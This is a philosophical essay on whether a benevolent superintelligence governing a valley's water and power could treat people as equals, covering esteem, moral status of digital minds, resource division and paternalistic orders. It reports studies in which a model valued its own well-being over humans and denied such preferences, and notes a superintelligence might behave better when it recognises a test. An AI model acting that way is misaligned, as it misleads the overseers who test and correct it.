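| 400 | 9 |
| 800 | 1 |

A chess player rated 100 points below her opponent wins often enough to keep hoping, and after a year's practice she may be ahead. A club player can be 800 points below a grandmaster, but the club player's daughter may become a grandmaster. If every human were permanently 800 points below every machine, knowing which player was human would be enough to predict the winner. Esteem for achievement would then become, in effect, esteem for one kind of being over another.

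The insistence on equal political power could still hold, because it never depended on equal talent. A superintelligence might also lack vanity, the desire for more esteem than others get, which Anderson considers the central motive for hierarchy. It would then not want to build monuments to itself, though people might build them anyway. Anderson argues that groups can be vain too, so the city's residents could start to look down on the district's residents because the superintelligence's computers were in the city.

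### What a superintelligence would think of people

A superintelligence that knew people well would know what they were bad at, but it might avoid holding them in lower esteem by rating them on many scales. Egalitarians often recommend this among humans, so that as many people as possible can excel at something. Wolff quotes Simone Weil, who wanted people to treat the miner and the minister as having different vocations, neither above the other, like the poet and the mathematician.

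A superintelligence would presumably lead on most scales that measure performance, but people admire more than performance. They admire an engineer for risking her life when she climbs out onto the dam in a storm to free a jammed gate, whereas a machine that freed it by remote control would risk only a motor. People also admire what someone achieves with limited means, so getting 60 dates right with a notebook and a look at the sky may be more impressive than getting 95 right with a thousand sensors.

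Praise from a superintelligence risks being condescending. A father can sincerely praise his four-year-old's drawing without regarding her as his equal in art. Anderson notes that stereotypes of incompetence also serve to justify dismissing what people say and controlling them for their own good. A superintelligence could praise human courage and still look down on humans, dismiss what they say and control them. We can test whether its praise is more than kindness by asking whether it would admire the same courage in a being as able as itself.

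Porro doubts that societies can create as many scales of esteem as egalitarians hope, because strangers pay attention to few traits. This doubt applies less to a superintelligence that had known everyone in the valley for years. It could notice that the farmer was a poor judge of watering dates, an excellent judge of people and the only person her brother would listen to, though her neighbours might still notice only her barley.

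The superintelligence could also decline to rate people. Carter (2011), in *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, asks in what sense people are equal enough to justify treating them equally. He answers that respecting people means treating them as "opaque", attending only to their outward features as agents. Carter (2022), in *Basic Equality and Contexts of Opacity Respect*, describes this as "evaluative abstinence", a refusal to act on evaluations of someone's basic capacities for agency. A polling clerk shows opacity respect when he checks a voter's name and hands her a ballot without wondering how well she understands monetary policy.

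This relies on the idea of a range property, which someone has fully as long as they fall within a certain range. John Rawls illustrated it with a circle. Some points inside the circle are nearer the centre than others, but all of them are equally inside. In the same way, two adults may differ in how well they reason and still both be fully persons.

Carter's abstinence concerns what one acts on and doesn't require ignorance, so even a superintelligence that couldn't help seeing human limits could practise it. Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, says that having reasons to attend only to the range property does not entail denying the differences beneath it. The clerk doesn't know how well the voter reasons, but the superintelligence could probably tell from three of the farmer's messages how well the farmer does. It would then have to keep that knowledge out of its decisions, as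 jurors must when a judge tells them to disregard a confession they have just heard. Jurors may find this very hard, but a superintelligence might be much better at it.

This reply addresses conduct better than attitudes, because a superintelligence that never acted on its low opinion of the farmer's reasoning would still hold that opinion. Carter's proposal therefore secures a kind of recognition respect but does not change the superintelligence's esteem for the farmer. This is less of a loss than it sounds, since an accurate opinion of someone's particular abilities is not contempt.

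Benevolence creates a further difficulty, because helping people often requires rating their abilities. If a man keeps misreading the superintelligence's messages, it should notice and write more simply. Carter accepts that abstaining from such ratings suits some contexts and not others. To answer the charge that his theory would forbid ordinary assessments of ability, Carter (2019) distinguishes two versions of it in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*. In one, only the state owes citizens opacity respect. In the other, individuals must also show it for basic capacities, and the state must extend it to certain other capacities. A superintelligence might fall under different rules depending on its role. When it helped the man with his letters, it could adapt to his abilities, but when it divided the water on the council's behalf, it could not give him less of a hearing because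 he was slow.

Opacity respect would make people equal to one another in the superintelligence's dealings with them. It wouldn't clearly make them equal to the superintelligence, because Carter thinks respected persons fall within a normal range, and a superintelligence would be far outside the normal human range. People and the superintelligence would have the same status only if the range had a minimum but no maximum.

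### Present models as judges of human work

Language models already judge human work, and they seem to like it less than people do. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Laurito and colleagues showed models two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model, and had them choose. The published version used 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films. The same five models wrote descriptions and chose between them, seeing each pair in both orders. Human research assistants judged some of the pairs without knowing who had written what. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 36 per cent of the time, while the models did so 77 to 95 per cent of the time.

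Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the study's public records, which contain 21,828 valid choices, and found no clear sign that this preference came from each model favouring its own prose. Models chose their own text about 2 percentage points more often than the general appeal of each text and the general leaning of each judge would predict. The 95 per cent interval ran from about −1 to 5 points, so the true figure could easily be zero. The data would very probably have revealed a preference of 5 points, but could have missed one of 2 or 3. Because the reanalysis used existing records, it doesn't show whether the main result would recur with new texts and newer models.

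Other experiments had mixed results. Żatuchin ran the same test on a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one that a model had written. The models favoured their own passages by about 15 points. But a model's own passage also restates the answer the model would already give, so the models may have favoured these passages for their content rather than their authorship. Another study that Żatuchin cites found that models score predictable text higher whoever wrote it, which suggests that they favour familiar text.

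*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) found that people had little preference between human and machine text without labels, in tasks such as summarising and persuading. Readers would probably notice if machine prose were plainly better, so this is some evidence that the models don't prefer it for its quality. Human judges can be wrong, though, and the models' preference might still reflect better writing.

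The models were choosing between descriptions, so a preference for a certain style would explain the results even if the models don't think poorly of people. Even so, Laurito and colleagues warn that such models could implicitly discriminate against humans in general if they make economic decisions. If a model screened applications for drought relief, a farmer who wrote her own could lose to a neighbour who had a machine write his. A benevolent superintelligence would want to correct such a bias, and it should be better than GPT-4 at finding it. The experiments are a reason to check a superintelligence for this bias, though we can't predict from them what it would prefer.

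### Chess and Go after the machines won

Machines have been better than humans at chess since the 1990s. Anyone with a phone can now run a program that would beat the world champion, and spectators can use one to see grandmasters' mistakes as they happen, including mistakes they could never find themselves. People still admire grandmasters. In December 2024, 27 years after Deep Blue's win, Gukesh Dommaraju became world champion at 18 in a match with a $2.5 million prize fund. Consulting a program during a game is cheating, so human chess has kept its own scale of esteem even though everyone knows that programs play better.

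Go is a less cheerful example of how players rate themselves. Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history, lost 4–1 to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016. When he retired in November 2019, he said that even if he became the best player, there was an entity that nobody could defeat. Other professionals kept playing and studied the programs' moves. Korean fans gave one of them, Shin Jin-seo, a nickname that puns on "artificial intelligence" because he plays so much like a machine. They meant it as a compliment, but they were also measuring good play by the machine.

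These cases show that people can know exactly how far they fall short of a machine and still hold one another in high esteem. They are histories rather than experiments, so nobody can say how popular chess would be if the programs had stayed weak. They also concern games, which people watch partly because humans are playing, and nobody depends on a chess move the way a city depends on water. People in the valley might enjoy watching human hydrologists compete at forecasting the river, but they would use the superintelligence's forecast. A chess program is also better at only one thing, so a grandmaster who loses to it can still consider himself more intelligent.

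### Machines that seem to have feelings

A machine that seems human could also change how people rate one another. *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) reports five main studies and three supplementary ones on robots and virtual assistants. In the first, participants who saw robots as having more social and emotional ability attributed more of a mind to them and were more willing to support inconsiderate and inhumane treatment of employees. In the second, participants who saw such ability in a machine then ascribed less humanity to other people. The *Methodological Details Appendix* lists preregistrations for all five main studies.

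Kim and McGill explain this as assimilation, in which thinking about one example shifts people's judgement of the whole category towards that example. For instance, people who have just thought about a politician involved in a scandal trust politicians in general less. A machine that seems to have feelings looks enough like a person to influence how people think about humans. But people still think it has less of a mind than a human does, so thinking about it lowers their rating of humans.

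The effect depended on how the machine seemed to differ from people. When it had abilities incompatible with being human, participants contrasted people with it instead. When it seemed clever but not emotional, they attributed less of a mind to it and the dehumanisation was weaker. So intelligence alone doesn't seem to cause the effect. But a superintelligence would also have excellent social skills, and might seem warmer than most council staff.

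Experiments of this kind measure reactions to particular machines, not attitudes after decades of living with one. They also measure how much of a mind people attribute to others, which is different from how able they think others are. Even so, the theory suggests why a superintelligence might push the two judgements in different directions. Kim and McGill cite an earlier experiment in which people compared themselves with athletes. They rated themselves as more athletic after thinking about the racing driver Niki Lauda, a moderate example, and less athletic after thinking about the basketball player Michael Jordan, an extreme one. The possibilities are:

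| | People see the example as similar to them | People see the example as very different |
|---|---|---|
| They rate it below humans | Humans seem lower, as with the emotional machines | Humans seem higher |
| They rate it above humans | Humans seem higher, as with Lauda | Humans seem lower, as with Jordan |

A superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly everything, so people might think less of human cleverness after dealing with it. If they thought it had no feelings, or very strange ones, they might think more highly of human feeling. This is an extrapolation, but it complicates the advice in LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025) that companies stress AI's non-human capabilities. Telling the farmer's neighbours how unlike them the superintelligence is might make them kinder to one another, but also more convinced that human judgement is worthless.

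### How people would rate themselves

Porro reports that several philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon and Carina Fourie, object to some hierarchies of esteem because people at the bottom come to feel inferior and lose self-respect. Scanlon adds that these feelings would be worse in a genuine meritocracy, even though the competition would be fairer, because people who lost could no longer blame a rigged contest.

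Losing to a superintelligence might be easier to bear than losing to a neighbour, because nobody could think they would have matched it by working harder at school. People aren't ashamed of being slower than a train. Lee's retirement suggests that the loss is hardest on those who had hoped to be the best, and most people never had much chance of that.

But many people have been the best available to those around them. Suppose the farmer's neighbours used to ask her about blight, and now they ask the superintelligence. She knows as much as before and nobody thinks less of her, but she has lost one of the ways they showed their respect. The superintelligence could send some of them back to her. This would help only if she knew something useful, such as which corner of a field floods first, because she would probably realise if it was sending them out of kindness.

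## Standing and whose interests count

The superintelligence and the neighbours could all admire the farmer while the plan for the basin gave her harvest almost no weight. Her standing depends on how much her interests count in the plan, whatever anyone thinks of her. The superintelligence may have something at stake in the plan too, because its computers run on the dam's electricity and the drought has made electricity scarce. If it has interests of its own, someone has to decide how much they count against hers.

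### Whether the machine has interests

A thermostat works to keep a room at 20 degrees, but nobody wrongs it by opening a window. Many philosophers think a superintelligence couldn't be wronged either unless it was conscious. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) assumes that an AI with no experiences falls far short of being a person, and that one with the full range of human experiences is a person whatever else is true of it. He expects engineers to build machines that could reasonably be judged either way, because theories of consciousness range from those on which fundamental particles are conscious to those on which even dogs may not be.

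Schwitzgebel imagines a fire that traps six such robots in one room and five humans in another, with time to save only one group. If the rescuers treat the robots as persons, they should save the robots, but they may then be letting five people die to save appliances. If they give the robots no weight, they may be leaving six persons to burn. They could instead weight each robot by the probability that it is a person. At 15 per cent, six robots count as 0.9 of a person, and it would take 34 to outweigh the five humans. Schwitzgebel finds this unsatisfactory too. If the robots are persons, rescuers who follow the rule treat them as second-class, and if they aren't, the rescuers will still let people die to save objects whenever there are enough robots.

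He and Mara Garza have recommended not building machines whose status is unclear, though he doubts that companies and governments would hold back. The council might therefore have to share electricity with a machine that feels nothing. It could ask the superintelligence whether it feels anything. A superintelligence that wanted what was good for humans would have little reason to exaggerate, but even a sincere answer could be mistaken. Suppose, though, that the machine does have interests and everyone knows it.

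### Three routes to a higher status

Most philosophers hold that no being has higher moral status than a human. In the essay *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel describes three ways in which one might. (By "moral standing" he means moral status.)

A superintelligence might deserve more moral weight than humans if it has far more of the trait that gives humans their moral status. Classical utilitarians base status on the capacity for pleasure and pain, so a being that could feel far more of both might deserve much more weight. Others base it on reasoning, or on the ability to flourish through friendship, work and play, and a superintelligence might surpass people in those as well.

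A superintelligence might have a morally important capacity that people lack and can't imagine. A sea turtle can feel pain, which gives it some moral status, but it can't consider ethical norms, which may be why it has less status than a human. The turtle doesn't know that it lacks this capacity, and people might lack another one without knowing it. Schwitzgebel admits that he can describe this possibility only in the abstract. Someone who thinks that status rests on one feature, such as the capacity for pain, can reject it, but those who think that status rests on several features have no clear reason to believe that humans have them all.

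Finally, the machine might be impossible to count. The superintelligence at the dam could be one program on Monday, split into a thousand copies on Tuesday to watch a thousand gates, and merge on Wednesday with all the copies' memories intact. It is unclear how to apply "each person counts as one" to such a being. Schwitzgebel thinks people might treat it as one person for some purposes and give it greater consideration for other purposes, which would make its status partly superhuman.

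### Whether the scale stops at persons

Egalitarians can resist the argument that a superintelligence's greater capacities would give it higher moral status. Few people think that those with intense joys and sorrows deserve more consideration than placid people, or that better reasoners deserve more than worse ones. Schwitzgebel suggests that there is plausibly a threshold above which everyone has full status, regardless of further differences in capacity. A superintelligence would easily pass that threshold and would then have the same moral status as people.

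Rawls thinks people are equals because they share a range property, moral personality. Someone has it if they are able to form their own idea of a good life and to develop a sense of justice. The range has a lower limit but no upper one, so a machine with a finer sense of justice than any judge would fall within it along with everyone else.

In a 2009 article on human enhancement, Allen Buchanan asked whether people with biologically improved minds would have a higher status than everyone else. He argued that status has a threshold. On his view, anyone who can take part in practices of mutual accountability has the status of a person, and having more of this capacity doesn't raise it. The farmer can make a promise to the superintelligence, break it, and answer for having broken it, so she meets the threshold. The superintelligence may foresee the results of its promises much better, but that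 doesn't make them more binding than hers.

Arneson objects that Rawls doesn't say where the threshold lies or give a plausible reason why differences above it shouldn't matter. Suppose a dog's mental capacities score 10, the threshold is 50, the farmer scores 100 and the superintelligence scores 10,000. Defenders of the threshold must say that the 40 points between the dog and the threshold matter enormously, but that the 9,900 points between the farmer and the superintelligence don't matter at all.

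Jeff McMahan has raised a similar problem. People usually explain why they rank above animals by pointing to their higher capacities, and the same explanation seems to rank beings with much higher capacities above people. Shelly Kagan accepts that such beings could rank above people. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes his view that the weight of an interest depends partly on the status of whoever has it, and that status depends on psychological capacities that could reach superhuman degrees. For practical purposes, Kagan would sort beings into a few broad levels, which would keep ordinary people equal to one another but leave room for a higher level.

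Buchanan seems to have the better case if status rests on accountability, since a superintelligence can't be more answerable for a promise than a person is. His argument is harder to extend to the capacity for pleasure and pain, which has no obvious threshold for full status. It also doesn't easily account for infants or for people whose cognitive disabilities prevent them from taking part in mutual accountability, though almost everyone believes they have full status.

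For that reason, some philosophers base human status on something other than each individual's capacities, such as membership of humanity. In Jewish and Christian thought, God made human beings in his image, which is not a matter of degree. On such views, the farmer keeps her full status however far the machine surpasses her. But these views don't settle the machine's status, because a reason to give humans full status is not a reason to deny full or higher status to anything else. Schwitzgebel calls it "noxious bigotry" to exclude an AI merely because of its species. Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same status, whatever they are made of. Under that principle, a digital copy of the farmer would have the same status as her, but the principle is little help in judging the status of a superintelligence, whose mind might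 be quite unlike anyone's.

### A powerful servant

The superintelligence's interests might get less weight than they deserved. It could be benevolent towards humans without caring much about itself. Its builders could give it interests and also train it to set them aside. On a cold evening it might then shut down half its computers, and give up whatever it enjoyed doing on them, so that people in the district could heat their homes. If the council also ignored its interests, the superintelligence would control every gate in the valley and still have lower standing than the farmer. Similarly, a nanny in a rich household can decide when the heir goes to bed, while his parents arrange everything around him, including her days off.

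If the machine's interests deserved equal weight, it would have grounds for the complaint that egalitarians usually make on behalf of servants. It might never complain, but its silence would prove little if its builders had chosen its wishes. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether people may engineer minds that will reliably uphold human privileges. They think keeping those privileges could be defensible as a compromise, and compare it to protecting minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. They are less comfortable with engineering minds to want this, since many people would object to parents who used genetic engineering to give a child specific wishes.

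Another defence of putting humans first appeals to loyalty. States are more generous to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners, and a species might claim a similar right to favour its members. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing other human groups. They add that if loyalty depends on a shared social life, it could extend to machines that work as advisers and administrators. The farmer, for example, may deal with the superintelligence every week but never have met most of the people in the city.

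### A hundred units of electricity

A machine with the same moral status as a person could still have a stronger claim to a resource if it gained more well-being from it. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary", and distinguish it from a "super-patient", which has superhuman moral status. The idea of a super-beneficiary comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains so much from any sacrifice that utilitarians seem to have to sacrifice everyone to it.

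A digital mind could be a super-beneficiary in several ways. It might think thousands of times faster than a human and so fit many more hours of experience into a day. It might also need far fewer resources to live comfortably, or feel pleasures beyond the human range. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution probably made human pains stronger than human pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal affects them as much. Engineers could design a digital mind without that imbalance.

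Suppose that the hospital and other essential services have what they need, and that the dam has 100 units of electricity left. Each unit is worth 1 to a person and 50 to the machine, perhaps because the machine runs 50 times as fast as a human brain and gets 50 pleasant hours where a person would get one. If people receive h units and the machine receives the rest, the total benefit is

h + 50(100 − h) = 5,000 − 49h.

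Every unit that goes to people instead of the machine lowers the total by 49, so the total is highest when people receive nothing and the farmer spends the evening without light. The rule still gives people and the machine equal standing in one clear sense, because a benefit of a given size counts the same whoever receives it.

Changing the weights doesn't produce a moderate result either. If the council counted benefits to people 49 times as heavily as benefits to the machine, the machine would still get everything. If it counted them 51 times as heavily, people would get everything. To divide the electricity, the council needs a different kind of rule. The table compares five, with rounded figures:

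| Rule | Units for people | Units for the machine | Benefit to people | Benefit to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total benefit | 0 | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Priority to the worse-off side (square roots) | 2 | 98 | 2 | 4,902 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Equal benefits | 98 | 2 | 98 | 98 |
| People first | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Three of these rules have some claim to treat the two sides equally, but they give people very different amounts of electricity. Giving equal weight to each bit of benefit leaves people with nothing, dividing the electricity equally gives them half, and making both sides gain equally gives them nearly all of it.

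The rule in the table favours the worse-off side by taking the square root of each side's benefit before adding the results, so that further gains count for less the more a side already has. People still get only about 2 units. If the rule used natural logarithms instead, the split would be 50–50, however much the machine gained from each unit. The split depends heavily on which function the council uses, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that one function was correct.

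With equal shares, nobody has to measure the machine's well-being, so it can't gain anything by exaggerating. But equal shares lower the total benefit from 5,000 to 2,550, and for each unit people keep, the machine loses 50 times what they gain. This may seem acceptable if the machine is only missing out on extra pleasure, but it is much harder to accept if each unit could spare either the machine 50 hours of agony or a person one hour of boredom.

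Shulman and Bostrom say that a simple utilitarian would transfer everything to super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. They suggest a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent, which would lose a utilitarian almost nothing. Humans might still get over 90 per cent of what they could want, because digital minds would make the world so rich that even a ten-thousandth of its wealth would be enormous. The compromise doesn't help when a resource is scarce. In a drought with 100 units of water, humans would receive a hundredth of a unit.

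A machine that kept all 100 units could be perfectly impartial, but it would not be benevolent towards humans. So its builders would have to decide whether it should be impartial or favour humans. They could avoid much of the conflict by giving it wishes that take few resources to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. The council could give that wish as much weight as any human wish without taking any electricity from the farmer.

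### When one machine becomes many

A rule of equal shares also requires counting the claimants. Suppose 99 people and one machine divide the 100 units and get one each. The machine then splits into 901 copies, and each copy claims a share. With 1,000 claimants, each gets a tenth of a unit, and the 99 people's combined share falls from 99 units to 9.9.

Schwitzgebel points out that making all the copies live on a single share would remove the incentive to split, but would harm any copy that wants to go on living separately. That copy would have to be very poor or merge with the others, which might be like dying. Shulman and Bostrom raise the same problem for a universal basic income, since equal payments to a fast-growing population of digital minds could fall below what a human needs to survive. They suggest asking what rules people would accept if they could copy themselves. A human who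 could do so might have to share his vote with his copies, or show in advance that he could support them, and it would not be discriminatory to require the same of a machine.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways in which machines could outweigh people. They define a super-beneficiary as a single being that is better than any human at turning resources into its own well-being, but their first reason for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds could become very numerous. A utilitarian may not care about the difference, since one machine that gains 50 from a unit adds as much to the total as 50 machines that gain 1 each from a unit. Under equal shares, however, the single machine would get as much as one person, while the 50 machines would get as much as 50 people. Equal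 shares therefore protect the farmer from a machine with very strong interests, but not from a large number of machines with ordinary ones.

### Weighing some people above others

Even a superintelligence that asked for nothing could create a hierarchy of standing among people. Van Wietmarschen (2024) notes in *Moral equality and social hierarchy* that utilitarians express moral equality by giving equal weight to each person's happiness. A principle that weighted happiness by sex or race would be incompatible with moral equality.

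Equal weight does not require equal treatment, because people's needs differ. Suppose the superintelligence must cut off either a city household, which would be cold for four hours, or the farmer's, which would be cold for six. With equal weights, it cuts off the city household. If it counts city residents double, the four hours count as eight and it cuts off the farmer. She can't tell from one cold evening which weights it used, because it could also have cut her off under equal weights if the city household's need had been greater. She would have to see the weights or compare many decisions.

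The superintelligence could use such weights and still be generous enough to everyone that the district was warmer than in any winter before it took over. But people in the city would rank above people in the district. Kolodny's theory covers this complaint more easily than a complaint about the superintelligence's own rank, because here some natural persons rank above others.

A model might pick up such weights without anyone choosing them, from its training text or from the people who rated its answers in training.

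### How language models trade lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure how existing language models weigh different interests. They asked a model which of two outcomes it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In one experiment, the outcomes differed in how many people were saved from terminal illness and which country they came from. The researchers asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, because a model's choice often depends on which comes first.

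They then looked for a scale of values that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies around a mean μ with variance σ², and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time, and the further apart they are, the more consistently it chooses the better one. The researchers tested 23 models on 500 outcomes. The answers of larger models fitted such a scale better. The largest models also rarely went round in circles, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples sampled.

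To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country, a·ln(N) + b, to the utility a model assigned to saving N people, then calculated how many people from one country had the same utility as a given number from another. By this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese lives above American ones. At the extremes, one Nigerian life was worth roughly 20 American lives. In another experiment, which used years of healthy life, it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some humans. The researchers say the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

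The curve can make a small preference look large. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. With a difference in b of 0.46, the rate is about 1.6 lives to one if a is 1. If a is 0.2, which means that the number of people saved hardly affects the model's preferences, the rate is about 10 to one. A rate of 10 to one could therefore reflect a strong preference for one nationality, or a small preference combined with near indifference to the number of people saved.

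The wording of the questions matters too. One critic reran part of the experiment with the researchers' published code and found that GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, sometimes preferred receiving $30 to a stranger's being saved from terminal illness. When he asked why, the model's answer suggested that it was choosing between two pieces of news and hadn't taken choosing the money to mean letting the stranger die. When he rewrote the options to state who would die in each case, GPT-4o-mini saved the stranger more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Both it and GPT-4o also showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions, though the exchange rates between lives still weren't exactly one to one.

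The paper's first author replied that GPT-4o-mini saved the stranger when he tried the question about the $30 himself, and that sums of money ranked near the bottom in the original experiment. He said the questions were meant to compare states of the world and that the rates stayed similar under several other wordings. But he reported that the rates moved much closer to one-to-one when models could reason before answering, and that asking a model to play a different character changed its values.

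The evidence for selfishness is weaker still. The critic found that GPT-4o-mini valued healthy years for "you" far less when a note explained that "you" meant an AI assistant, and less again when the wording was "an AI assistant" without "you". The model may have been answering partly as a human would.

A later re-test put similar questions to newer models and again found lopsided rates, but the same doubts about wording apply. None of these experiments put real lives at stake, and choosing a letter in a questionnaire is very different from running an ambulance service. The experiments are reasonable evidence that training can leave a model with uneven preferences that nobody intended, but poor evidence of how large those preferences are or whether the model would act on them.

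At the dam, the council could test the superintelligence's conduct more directly by sending it hundreds of pairs of requests for electricity, with the two requests in each pair identical except for a name, an address or a nationality, and comparing the decisions. Researchers test employers for discrimination in the same way, using pairs of job applications. The superintelligence might recognise the test and behave better during it, so the council would also have to look at its ordinary decisions.

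If the weights turned out to be uneven, someone would have to choose better ones. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members had profiles drawn from US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, and the effect carried over to questions outside the training set. The valley could hold an assembly of real people, but if it allocated seats by population, the city would have most of them. The farmer might then reasonably want a rule that prevents any majority from voting to give her interests less weight.

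## Whether commands imply lower esteem

The farmer might resent taking orders from the machine that ran the basin, even if its plan gave her interests their full weight. People who give orders sometimes do think little of those who take them, but people often suspect this even when it isn't true. A conductor tells the first violinist when to come in, though he may not play the violin at all, and a lookout who shouts "Hard to port!" to his captain isn't criticising her seamanship.

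What an order implies about someone depends on the reason for giving it. We can ask what the superintelligence would have to believe about the farmer for its reason to be good. We can also imagine that a second superintelligence, equal to the first, owned the farm instead. If the first would have the same reason to give its equal the same order, the order doesn't depend on a low opinion of humans. We assume that the council has authorised all the orders discussed here, so the superintelligence's right to command isn't in doubt.

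### Orders that settle a shared plan

The machine can order a farmer to draw water from the dam on Tuesdays without thinking that the farmer would have chosen badly. If forty farms share the dam and ten draw water each day, a full round takes four days. There are 40!/(10!)⁴, or about 5 × 10²¹, ways to divide the farms among the days, and if the farms are alike, all are equally good. The machine gives the order because it has to pick one of them.

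Elizabeth Anscombe, in *On the Source of the Authority of the State* (1978), traced authority to necessary tasks that people can carry out only with some obedience. John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), argued that a group can settle on a common plan only by unanimity or by authority. He added that a more intelligent and dedicated group may need more authority, because its members will think of more good ways to reach their goal. Forty hydrologists, for example, would think of more good rotas than forty beginners, and so would have more to choose between. Forty superintelligences might settle the matter in a millisecond, but they would still need a rule that each of them followed because it was the rule.

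Cornell makes a similar point about daylight saving time in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*. An employee who would like more light in the evening can't start work an hour early if her office opens at nine. When the government moves everyone's clocks, it can tell her that it did so because she couldn't have arranged the change alone, not because it doubts her judgement of what is good for her.

If all the rotas are equally good, though, the farmers could draw lots. The shared task explains why someone has to decide, but not why it should be the superintelligence. Anyone who wants the superintelligence to decide because the farmers would choose badly is relying on a different reason, which is less flattering to the farmers.

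Anderson notes that participatory democracy becomes harder to manage as organisations grow, which is partly why large ones leave decisions to people who hold particular offices. Her 2008 essay *Expanding the Egalitarian Toolbox* argues that where production requires coordination by command, egalitarians should limit hierarchy rather than abolish it, and that bureaucracy can help. In a bureaucracy, authority belongs to the office, and rules limit what its holder may demand. A tax inspector can order a farmer to produce her receipts, but he can't order her to run his errands. If she captains the village cricket team he plays for, she may give him orders on Saturday.

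Rules of this kind may not be enough. In *Relational Egalitarianism, Institutionalism, and Workplace Hierarchy*, Berkey imagines a boss who makes it clear that she considers her own interests more important than her subordinate's. Berkey thinks any hierarchical firm leaves room for this, however well the law constrains it. People in such a firm can relate as equals only if they accept one another's equal status and act on it even when their position would let them do otherwise. A superintelligence without vanity might do this better than most managers. But the farmer would have to accept her own equal status too, which may be harder with a machine than with the inspector, whose job she could have had if she had passed the exam.

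### Orders that protect or warn

A superintelligence might order a farmer to keep her drains shut while a dam releases water, because the river is high then and water from the fields could flood the village downstream. It can give this order without thinking less of her, because it only needs to believe that she might open the drains, as anyone might. Laws against theft likewise apply to everyone, and honest people don't feel accused by them. But if the superintelligence sent the order to her alone, when her neighbours had drains just like hers, she could reasonably ask why it thought less of her.

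Some orders that protect others still involve a judgement about how someone runs her own life. Suppose the machine forbids the farmer to sleep in her barn below the dam because a rescue crew would have to fetch her in a flood. The crew would be in danger only because she had chosen a bad place to sleep. Cornell thinks motorcycle helmet laws imply that riders choose badly, even when governments defend the laws by pointing to the public cost of injuries. If anything, this defence makes the laws more abrasive, because it suggests that the government cares about riders' bad choices only when other people pay for them.

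An emergency order can imply even less about the person who receives it. If the machine tells a farmer, "The dam's gates open in ten minutes, so leave the lower fields now," it assumes that she doesn't know about the gates, and it would send the same message to another superintelligence that had lost its sensors. It could tell her about the gates and let her decide, but an order is quicker to take in, and the machine may need to count on the fields being empty. Neither reason requires it to think she would have stayed.

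The case is different if the farmer could never understand the explanation, even with plenty of time. Suppose the machine tells her to keep the sluice between her land and the dam half shut for nine nights in November, for reasons about groundwater across the whole basin that no human can follow. It would explain those reasons to an equal, so this order does rest on a limit of hers. But the limit is narrow, and every hydrologist in the valley shares it. A benevolent machine should still be slow to decide that someone can't follow an explanation, since people also say "it's too complicated for you" when they don't want to explain. It could at least tell her what would happen to her neighbours' wells if she left the sluice open, and let her check the wells in December.

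### Orders about the farmer's own choices

Suppose the council lets each farm store some water behind the dam. Every spring the farmer says she will save hers for the next year's sowing, and every August she uses it up. The superintelligence orders her not to touch it before April. It believes she won't do what she herself thinks best, though it doesn't claim to know better than she does what is good for her. Cornell counts this as paternalism too. He says such an order implies more that she is "dysfunctional as an agent" than that she misjudges her own good.

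A command largely stops implying lower esteem if the person receiving it asked for it. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and he was still their captain while he was tied up. If a farmer asks the machine in spring to lock her reserve, and it refuses to unlock it for her in August, it is acting on her own judgement about her habits.

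Without the farmer's request, the machine might mistake one of her preferences for a weakness. She may enjoy greenery in August more than she admits in spring. Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism* cites Arneson's remark that a person's settled values may include a liking for impetuous decisions.

Suppose she also works winter shifts on the crew that clears ice from the dam. She knows the accident figures as well as the superintelligence does, and she isn't weak-willed. She thinks the work is worth the risk, partly because her father did it. The superintelligence thinks a longer, safer life would be better for her, so it orders her off the crew. To give this order, it has to believe that its view of what is good for her is better than hers, and that hers shouldn't settle the matter.

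Begon's survey distinguishes helping people reach their own goals from making them pursue ends that someone else considers good for them, whether or not they agree. The order about the reserve does the first, and the order about the crew does the second. Stopping the farmer would be easier to defend if she didn't know how often people fell. John Stuart Mill thought one could hold back a man who was about to step onto a rotten bridge if the man didn't know it was rotten. Most opponents of paternalism would let him cross once he knew.

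### The argument that paternalism insults people

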